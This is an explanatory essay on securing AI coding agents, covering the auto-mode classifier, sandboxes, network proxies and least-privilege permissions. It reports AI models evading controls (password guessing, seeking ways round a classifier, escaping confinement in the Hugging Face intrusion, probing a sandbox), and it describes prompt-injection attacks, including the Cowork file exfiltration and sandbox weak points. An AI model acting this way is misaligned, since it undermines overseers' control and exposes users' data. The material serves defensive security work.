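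Better training would probably help a model learn to stop and ask before sending credentials to a stranger. But the prompt didn't show who had written the request or who controlled the address, which were the facts that made it harmful. An honest employee could type much the same request for a legitimate transfer, and a model that balks at every such request is less useful. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, Opus 4.8 refused 95.1% of malicious requests, such as writing malware, and helped with 92.1% of sensitive but permitted ones. In tests of harmful computer use, it refused 81.7% of requests, down from 89.3% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this drop largely to the newer model being more willing to start a task without examining what it might be for, a trait most users would like most of the time.

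By August 2026 Anthropic had given auto mode a category of actions that the classifier is supposed never to approve, whatever the user says. One of these is sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This addresses the February case more directly than training the model to be suspicious, because the user's instruction is no longer sufficient permission. It still depends on the classifier recognising what the command does, and an employee could presumably also be persuaded by an email to leave auto mode.

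### Models without their usual restraint

Developers sometimes reduce a model's refusals on purpose. For example, a test of how well a model can hack would measure very little if the model declined to take part. OpenAI says that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A safety case for such a test cannot rely on the model's restraint, because the developer has deliberately weakened it.

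Training poses a similar problem, because the model has to run, and often use tools, before it has learned to behave. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that an early snapshot of the model had guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. After a classifier wrongly blocked its code change, an intermediate snapshot worked out what had triggered the false alarm and looked for a way around the classifier. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, counting both the finished model and its snapshots.

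None of this applies to ordinary customers, who never receive a helpful-only variant or a half-trained snapshot, so it is a weak reason for a small business to sandbox its coding assistant. It matters mainly to developers and testing institutes, and to anyone whose systems their experiments can reach, such as Hugging Face, which was not a party to OpenAI's test.

### From one setting to another

A model that resists attack in one kind of work may be vulnerable in another. In the coding tests in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, injections succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, a larger model, which was slightly less often than against Opus 5. In the browser tests, without safeguards, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Someone who compared the two models only on the coding results could not have predicted this difference.

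Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 274 papers for *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) and concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy. They also found that agents built for hacking got much of their power from the software around the model, and that the model without that software often refused the same task when asked directly.

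Testing is still useful, and engineers rely on samples to judge aircraft and medicines. But the sample has to resemble the conditions of use, and an agent's conditions change whenever somebody connects a new tool or an attacker publishes a new page. Wider testing helps, and the browser result is a reason to do it, but it only estimates the agent's behaviour in more settings and doesn't limit that behaviour. The inference from tests is even weaker for models that recognise when someone is testing them.

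### Putting the premises into a formula

For a single task, the premises fit into one expression:

Expected loss = P(violation) × P(boundary fails | violation) × damage

The vertical bar means "given". A violation is an attempt, for any reason, to do something harmful that the agent ought not to do, even if a deceived user asked for it. The boundary fails if nothing blocks the attempt, whether because of a bug or because the policy permitted the action. Damage is the average loss when a violation occurs and the boundary fails. Multiplying by the number of tasks in a month or a year gives the loss over that period.

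The middle term is how often the boundary fails during a violation, which can be much higher than how often it fails in general. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent commits violations in one session in 1,000 and that the sandbox fails in one session in 10,000. If the sandbox is no more likely to fail during a violation than at any other time, both happen in one session in ten million. But if half of all sandbox failures happen during violations, both happen in one session in 20,000, which is 500 times as often. The sandbox then fails in one of every 20 sessions that contain a violation.

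An agent that is trying to get past a restriction looks for weak points in its sandbox that ordinary programs rarely run into. The skill that lets a model think of a way round a rule also helps it find holes in the software that enforces the rule. The difficult tasks and long runs that make violations more likely also give the agent more time to find one.

Whether a violation causes a loss depends partly on the sandbox. An intermediate snapshot of Opus 5 tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a strategy much like one that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had used to get past the limits of some training environments. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the same vulnerability, so the violation caused no loss. If Anthropic had judged the earlier environments only by programs that never tried such a strategy, it would have overestimated how secure they were.

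The middle term also depends on the cause of the violation. If an agent deletes the wrong branch because it misread a request, its command is no more likely to find a bug in the sandbox than any other command. But the sandbox may well permit the command, and then the boundary fails without a bug. A more careful calculation adds up separate products for mistakes, injections, deceived users and deliberate circumvention. Nobody has reliable numbers for all of them, and the formula is more useful for showing which assumptions an argument depends on than for producing a budget figure.

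The damage term is easier to control. Keeping production credentials off the machine reduces what an agent can do even after it escapes. A developer who trusts neither probability can set both to 1 and judge whether the remaining damage is tolerable, which even excellent test results can't show.

### Are robust models sufficient?

Models have quickly become harder to attack, perhaps so hard that the concerns above are out of date. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. To test Opus 5, Anthropic had professional attackers write injections for 129 browser environments, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's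 admission the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

A second test supports the objection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three of its models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with the comparable setting in Codex, 5.83% succeeded. Even with the safeguards off, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%. However, the attackers had developed their material against Opus 4.7, so they hadn't tuned it to the models or safeguards in the test.

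Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 browser environments, but if these are a fair sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of similar environments, at 95% confidence. The result also depended on auto mode's safeguards, which are detectors that scan incoming content for injections and a classifier that checks outgoing actions. Without them, attackers failed in 118 of the environments but got through in the other 11.

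Those checks are models too, so the same objection can be raised about using one model to guard another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that combining models improves protection, but notes that attackers can prepare a separate attack on each and use them together to defeat both. The paper also argues that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that relies on it to judge authorisation can be right about what an action does but wrong about whether anyone allowed it.

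Auto mode's own errors fit that description closely. Anthropic's widely quoted figure is that it catches 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* bases this figure on 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might accept a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

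Anthropic designed the classifier to be difficult to mislead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain an injection. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts for tasks in managing software systems and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17%. Ordinary work is less ambiguous, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's number. A good part of the excess came from file edits. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, so improving the classifier's judgement would not catch those misses.

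The classifier does well compared with a tired human. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results strongly support preferring auto mode to habitual clicking, but they don't justify removing the sandbox. If the classifier stops 83% of overeager actions and the ones it misses are no worse than the rest, it cuts the expected loss from those actions to about a sixth, but the worst case stays the same. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Willison wrote in March 2026 that he trusted deterministic restrictions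 on files and networks far more than protections like auto mode.

A customer who relies on a model's robustness to attacks can also lose some of it by upgrading. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. Anthropic considered the newer model a better compromise because it mistook harmless content for an attack less often.

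### Boundaries have bugs too

Sandboxes and proxies are software and can fail, so it may seem arbitrary to trust them more than a model that is also imperfect. The Hugging Face intrusion strengthens this objection, because agents got out through a service that was part of their own confinement.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident in that case shows a poor implementation of known principles, not that containment is hopeless. The agents could reach the internet indirectly through a service meant only for fetching software packages, so some requests escaped the check. This violated complete mediation, the principle that every request must be checked.

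One can always say afterwards that a broken boundary was not built properly, which could sound like an excuse. The paper's more useful point is that people can read an explicit policy and explain a decision by pointing to a rule. They can also check the policy and its enforcement against a specification, which goes further than trying known attacks. And if they narrow the set of permitted actions, everything that was already forbidden stays forbidden. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, as the step from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 showed.

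A security boundary's guarantee holds only if the enforcement is correct and nobody changes it, so a bug can defeat it. Boundaries therefore don't necessarily fail less often than models. But engineers can usually find and repair the fault in a boundary, and the repair then applies to every model behind it. Whether this is still enough when the model is better than the engineers at finding such faults is disputed.

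A boundary and a model tend to fail for different reasons, unless the model is attacking the boundary. Having both therefore helps less as the model gets better at finding holes in the boundary and more likely to look for them.

### The work left for alignment

Alignment still matters because the probability of a violation is one of the factors in the formula, and reducing it tenfold reduces the expected loss tenfold if the other factors stay the same. A model that isn't inclined to search for holes also keeps the middle term low. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. A better sandbox might have contained the agents, but it would not have stopped them from trying to get out.

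An agent can also do much harm using only the permissions it needs for its work. An agent allowed to edit a folder can ruin the files in it, and a coding agent can write a subtle flaw into a program without making a forbidden request. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" depend on what counts as sensitive in the circumstances, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages cannot express. The paper also leaves aside how to stop models from flattering, inventing facts or deceiving. For all of these problems, a developer depends on the model's judgement or on someone checking its work.

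The premises also do not imply that today's models have hostile aims. Anthropic says it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice, and it tuned auto mode for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes instead. The premises do not require the heaviest isolation everywhere either. An agent that summarises public web pages, holds no credentials and cannot send anything out can misbehave fairly often without doing much harm.

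## How does a sandbox hold when the model inside it tries to leave?

A sandbox holds if the software enforcing it has no bug that the agent can exploit and its settings don't permit what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software has held up across its products, and that the flaws were in the parts Anthropic built around it.

In this section's running example, a developer asks a coding agent to work on a repository. A file in the repository contains instructions to read the developer's cloud key from its usual place in the home folder and send it to an outside address, and the model follows them. These are the same two actions as in Anthropic's February email exercise, but here the instructions come from a file and the user doesn't know about them.

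### From a permission check to a virtual machine

The weakest arrangement is a permission check in the harness. The agent's commands run under the developer's own account, with access to all of the developer's files, programs and network connections, so harmful code doesn't have to break through any barrier to get out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can inspect a tool call before running it, but can't see or control what a process does once the call has started it. An approved test command, for example, runs whatever the project's test script contains, including any line the agent has just added. The check takes almost no computing time, but someone has to answer its prompts, and people get tired of them.

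A process sandbox moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must send the kernel requests, known as system calls, to open a file, start a process or use the network. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts what a process may do. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own limited view of the files and the network. It can also use seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls, to block Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. These limits also apply to any process the command starts, so rewriting the test script no longer gets the model around them.

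A sandboxed command still shares the host's kernel, and by default in Claude Code it can read nearly the whole disk. It can escape if the kernel has a bug or the settings are too permissive. For example, a command that can write to a shell startup file can add lines that the developer's next terminal session will run outside the sandbox, with full access. Anthropic therefore blocks writes to startup files in the project folder and to the files that configure Claude Code, even where commands can otherwise write freely.

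The process sandbox barely slows anything down, but some tools don't work in it, including Docker, most database drivers and, on macOS, Git over SSH. A developer can exempt these tools, which then run with full access. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, although an administrator can change all of these settings.

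A container gives the code inside it its own file system, list of processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let code out. The main practical difference is that a process sandbox starts with the developer's machine and removes access to parts of it, while a container starts with a nearly empty file system and the developer adds what the task needs. The whole harness can also run inside a container. Anthropic points out that this isolates the agent's file tools and helper programs, whereas its own built-in sandbox covers only shell commands.

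How well a container isolates the agent depends on its setup. The hardened example in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* removes administrative powers, makes the system files read-only, disconnects the network and limits memory and the number of processes. Containers run almost as fast as ordinary programs, but someone has to build and maintain them.

A container can also run behind a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. The best known is gVisor. Malicious code has to exploit a bug in gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. According to Anthropic's guide, pure computation runs about as fast under gVisor as without it and simple system calls take about twice as long, but work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. That could be a nuisance for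 a coding agent that searches and builds large projects.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and a program called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep the virtual machine apart from the host. An agent that exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To reach the host, it also needs a bug in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates devices such as disks. The virtual machine still shares the physical hardware with the host, along with any folders the host mounts in it.

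Anthropic's guide rates the overhead of virtual machines as high. But it notes that Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running them, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. NVIDIA says the overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives every agent its own small virtual machine.

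The two guides disagree slightly about whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and says gVisor's guarantees are different and potentially weaker. Anthropic rates both as excellent if set up correctly, but warns that a virtual machine's security depends heavily on the quality of its hypervisor and device software. The choice hardly matters for the cloud key, since an agent can read a file and open a connection without attacking any kernel.

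### Closing the network

A sandbox's limits on files and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with an open network can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file can easily escape the sandbox and get a network connection.

Under default denial, sandboxed code starts with no route to the outside. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a private network that is connected to nothing. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all, which may annoy developers, but if programs could bypass the proxy, it would restrict only those that used it.

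By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname the program gives. Many sites share a hosting provider's servers, so a program can sometimes name an approved site but address the encrypted request to another, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts traffic can inspect the real request, but the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords.

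Even looking up a hostname can leak data. The lookup sends the name to whoever runs the name server for that domain, so an agent that can look up any name can leak data by hiding it in the name, even if it never makes a connection. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated, trusted servers. Claude Code's proxy avoids more of the problem by checking each name against the list before looking it up.

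A domain lookup can also return a dangerous address, because whoever controls the domain can point it at the developer's own machine or at the address where a cloud server collects its credentials. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused a connection if an allowed name leads only to local addresses like these. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the lookup returned.

The proxy and many other services that an agent might contact, such as a package server or a debugger on the same machine, can reach places that the sandbox can't. If the agent gets one of them to act for it, the agent can affect the outside world while the sandbox works as designed. Anthropic warns, for instance, that access to the socket that controls Docker is effectively access to the host. Every service reachable from inside the sandbox is therefore part of the boundary and the trusted computing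 base, as the package service was in the Hugging Face intrusion. Even a proxy without bugs will let data leave through an approved domain that accepts uploads.

### Credentials, leftovers and files that run too early

Like OpenAI's hosted containers, Claude Code on the web keeps real credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Git has only a credential made for that session. The proxy checks this credential and the request, for example to ensure the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

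This protects the secret better than the authority that comes with it, because a hijacked agent can still make any request that the proxy accepts. But the agent can't give an attacker a token that works later from another computer, and the check on the branch limits what the agent itself can do.

Developers should also discard the environment after use. A sandbox that runs for months collects cached credentials, downloaded packages and code from earlier projects, which an attacker who gets in later could use. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or command, or rebuilding on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines.

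Discarding the environment also removes anything harmful that an agent left in it, but not what the agent wrote elsewhere. The project folder, the agent's memory and its standing instructions all survive. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection in any of these is reloaded each time the agent starts. After an unattended run, the company recommends reviewing everything the agent could write to.

The boundary must also exist before any software reads an untrusted file. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that broke this rule. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file could define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's hook could run without the user's agreement or any involvement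 from the model. Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read project settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

A repository's project settings can also affect the sandbox itself. Claude Code ignores project settings that turn off file isolation. But before version 2.1.285, project settings could let Claude rerun failed commands outside the sandbox even after the user had disabled such reruns.

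### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of its three main agent products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

Claude.ai, the chat product, runs Claude's code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's files, so it has little to damage, but it also can't work on a project on the user's machine. The security problem is mostly the traditional one of protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from each other. Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts it had built itself, because attackers had already spent years testing gVisor and seccomp.

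Claude Code works on the developer's own machine. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts, reasoning that developers can read shell commands, and later added the process sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. The design's weak point is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

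Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine. The agent could see only two folders on the host, the one the user had picked and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store, and the virtual machine received only a limited session token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

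An agent that gained root (full administrator) access inside the virtual machine would defeat four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, because the guest kernel enforces them. The other two are enforced outside the virtual machine and would still hold. One is presumably the hypervisor, which keeps the rest of the host's files out of reach. The other is probably the host's network filter, since the security firm Pluto Security found that Cowork filters outgoing traffic on the host as well as inside the virtual machine. An agent with root could still ruin the shared folder and misuse the session's token. It could probably also disable a proxy that Anthropic later put inside the virtual machine to inspect requests to its own services.

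In the first version, the agent loop (the part of the harness that queries the model and carries out its tool calls) also ran inside the virtual machine. This design lacked Claude Code's weak point because no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to make exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine.

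Anthropic says this had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. The virtual machine does restrict that code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the loop on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local add-ons. A permission system in the application controls this access, so for these actions Cowork went from the strongest kind of boundary to the weakest.

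The loss is smaller than it sounds because a request to read a file names one path, and software can check a path much more reliably than it can predict what a shell command will do. The check can still go wrong. Anthropic mentions that a link inside the permitted folder may point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow the link before it decides whether to allow access.

By July 2026 the default had changed again. Anthropic now runs both the agent loop and the code on its own servers unless the user chooses otherwise. According to Anthropic's guide to remote sessions, a cloud session can still use local files, local add-ons and the browser on the user's computer while the desktop app is open and connected.

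### What happens to the cloud key

The table follows the planted instruction through each arrangement, assuming that the agent tries to carry it out with shell commands.

| Arrangement | Can the agent read the key? | Can the agent send it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check, after someone approves the command | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code's sandbox, default settings | Yes | Only if the user approves the address |
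| Claude Code's sandbox with the key masked | No: it gets a placeholder, or nothing on macOS | No, unless the settings release the real key to that address |
| Container, gVisor or virtual machine with only the project folder and a filtering proxy | No, unless the key is in the project | Only to an approved address |
| Container, gVisor or virtual machine with the home folder and an open network | Yes | Yes |
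| claude.ai | No: the user's disk isn't there | Nothing to send |
| Claude Cowork | Only if the key is in a shared folder | Only to an approved address |

A plain container with sensible settings stops the leak, but even the strongest virtual machine doesn't if its owner gives it the home folder and an open network. The choice between a container, gVisor and a virtual machine would matter if the planted file had instead got the agent to run a program that attacks the kernel. A single kernel bug could then be enough to escape from the plain container, but not from the other two.

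Claude Code's default sandbox is weaker than it appears in the table, for two reasons. If the user turns off all permission prompts, the proxy allows addresses that nobody has approved, unless someone has locked the list or blocked the address by name. The agent's file tool can also read the key even when it is hidden from the shell, so Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox when nobody is supervising it.

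### Leaks that need no escape

A sandbox can enforce every rule about files and addresses and still let information out. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), using the example of a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. Confining the program means stopping it from passing on the data it needs for its work.

Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which the program could leak the data. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write something for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill whose amount could encode a message. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For instance, the program could vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program could measure the changes.

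A program that can't contact any other program and keeps nothing between uses can't leak, but few useful programs could work that way. Lampson proposed instead that the operating system make the program's use of covert channels follow a pattern set by the customer, even if this slows the program down. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

A rate limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose a covert channel carries one bit per second. A 40-character key, with 64 possibilities for each character, contains 240 bits and would leak in four minutes. A gigabyte of source code would take about 250 years. This is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox, even if the sandbox seems to have no way out.

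Covert channels need a receiver who can measure the signal, so they matter more in data centres, where different customers share machines, than on a developer's laptop. Legitimate channels are harder to avoid, because a coding agent is supposed to produce code and messages, and either could contain a disguised key. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers can't be fully isolated, because the harness has to send its prompts and the files it reads to that provider.

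Isolation also does little to stop an agent from learning about its environment. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. They initially blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked the agent to find out how and why they had deployed it.

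The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username left in the container's settings, and the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had customised, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

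After each round the researchers tried to harden the sandbox, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. When they added a proxy to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to external services and identified AISI from their certificates. The proxy was evidently not the only route out, which is a failure of complete mediation. The agent made its other discoveries without such a failure, from information in files and services it was allowed to use.

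AISI had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what it could find out, not how often agents investigate unprompted. But an attacker could make the same request. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six related agents in more than 1,200 rounds of adversarial interaction. Attempts to get them to gather information about their surroundings succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent. Later stages of an attack, such as gaining more privileges or sending data out, generally succeeded less often. Requests to list folders or probe the network are usually ordinary troubleshooting, and the agents often treated them that way.

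Information an agent gathers can help it or an attacker choose a target, and the agent can hide that information in requests to outside services it is allowed to use. The agent can also work out that someone is testing it, as OpenClaw did, and behave differently. AISI doubts that removing every identifying detail would solve this, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

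## How does least privilege limit what a misbehaving agent can do?

Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions its task needs, so that services reject most of its harmful requests. A sandbox determines where the agent's code runs and which services it can contact, while permissions determine what its requests can do at those services. An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still empty a bank account if the bank accepts its login.

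Agents often have far more permission than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older, broad kind of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools on that repository. In a reported attack that exploited such excess permission, text planted in a public repository made an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing a failing build if that was the user's next task.

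Models sometimes use permissions they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time. Attackers can make this much worse. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that crafted attacks on four models succeeded 79% of the time on average against agents that planned first and 91% against agents that decided step by step. At least one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, is now old, so the rates may be lower today.

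### Identities and capabilities

Most systems attach permissions to an identity. A program logs in as a user and names the file or account it wants, and the system checks whether that user may access it. Other systems use capabilities, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines as unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and grant the right to access it. The holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one.

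*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the classic argument for capabilities with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler destroy the billing records.

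Checking file names inside the compiler would have been a poor fix because the folder held other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its permission to write to the folder and the user's permissions, with no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and the user would supply another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

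An agent that logs in with its user's full identity is almost by design a confused deputy. Its permissions all come from the user, but text from web pages, emails and code files also influences how it uses them. When the agent asks to open a private repository, the server accepts the user's login and grants access, even if text written by someone else led to the request.

Capabilities would have helped the compiler because its code was correct and only needed a way to specify which permission to use. A hijacked model with capabilities for two files can still use the wrong one, so the protection comes mainly from withholding capabilities. If an agent receives only a capability to read one repository, it cannot open a second one, however often an attacker mentions it.

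Some recent designs enforce least privilege in the software around the model. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes its actions as Scala programs, and all access to files, processes and the network goes through one library. The compiler tracks the capabilities the code uses and rejects language features that could hide them. *DelegateGuard* (2026) is for agents that delegate work to other agents. It ties each capability to a holder and a purpose and records whether anyone has revoked it, so it can refuse a sub-agent that tries to reuse old rights or create broader ones for its own helpers. It is meant to complement information-flow control.

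### The approved address in Claude Cowork

An attack on Claude Cowork in January 2026 showed how much a single network permission can allow. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, demonstrated how an attacker could steal a user's files without breaking out of the virtual machine. Anthropic later described the same attack, crediting an outside report without naming its source.

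Cowork's proxy allowed outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. An attacker's file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them using that key. Because the upload went to an approved address, the proxy let it through to the attacker's account.

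Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry on the list of allowed addresses as a grant of capabilities, because an entry permits every function at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed to reach the model on behalf of one user, but the entry that allowed this also let it upload files to any Anthropic customer's account.

Restricting the user's own Anthropic credentials would not have stopped the leak, because the upload didn't use them. The agent had the user's permission to read the files and the attacker's permission to store them, so, like Hardy's compiler, it used authority from two sources.

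Anthropic closed the gap with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily do this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

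Anthropic could use this fix because it runs the service and issues the token. A company whose agents use an outside storage provider has the same problem. Its proxy would need to identify which accounts at that provider belong to the company, or attach the right credential itself and refuse any other.

### Narrower credentials

A limited, revocable session token like Cowork's is a good replacement for a user's password even when nobody is attacking the proxy. Many such tokens also expire after a set time, which makes a stolen one less useful.

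Expiry limits how long an agent can misuse a permission, but the agent can still do a lot of damage before the permission expires. The PocketOS deletion reportedly took nine seconds, so a token valid for one minute would not have prevented it.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it lease more as needed, within limits its owner sets in advance. Each lease would expire, and would use part of a budget that refills over time. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The amount used would also depend on how many of three risky properties the session has: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. One property multiplies the amount by 1.5 and two multiply it by 3, but no session can have all three, however large its budget. Returning a permission doesn't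 remove its property from the session, since the model may still have the data in its context.

No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and models may not use the prices sensibly. The budget and the ban on combining all three properties don't depend on models doing so, because the software that issues credentials enforces both.

It is also unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity and permissions or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues say industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity. Anthropic thinks the answer may be a mixture of the two.

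File permissions can distinguish between reading, writing and deleting. Cowork can give an agent a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option suits an agent that edits documents, but the agent can presumably still replace a file's contents with nonsense, so anyone who cares about the contents also needs a backup.

A company also has to choose whether to set an agent's permissions by job or by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared the two approaches using 600 invented requests at a fictional company. Compared with giving the agent all 15 available permissions, limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of access, weighted by risk. Adding a classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

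This is a large improvement, but the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as access successfully removed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should make such mistakes in fewer than 10% of tasks. The classifier may also grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description, which is part of the wider problem that good policies are hard to write.

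### One tool, different arguments

Even permission to use one tool can be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what arguments the agent passes (such as an amount or a recipient), how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent inherits.

A tool call's arguments often distinguish a legitimate call from an attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added text to the same notice to make the agent redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows or blocks the whole tool can't stop the attack without also stopping the rent change.

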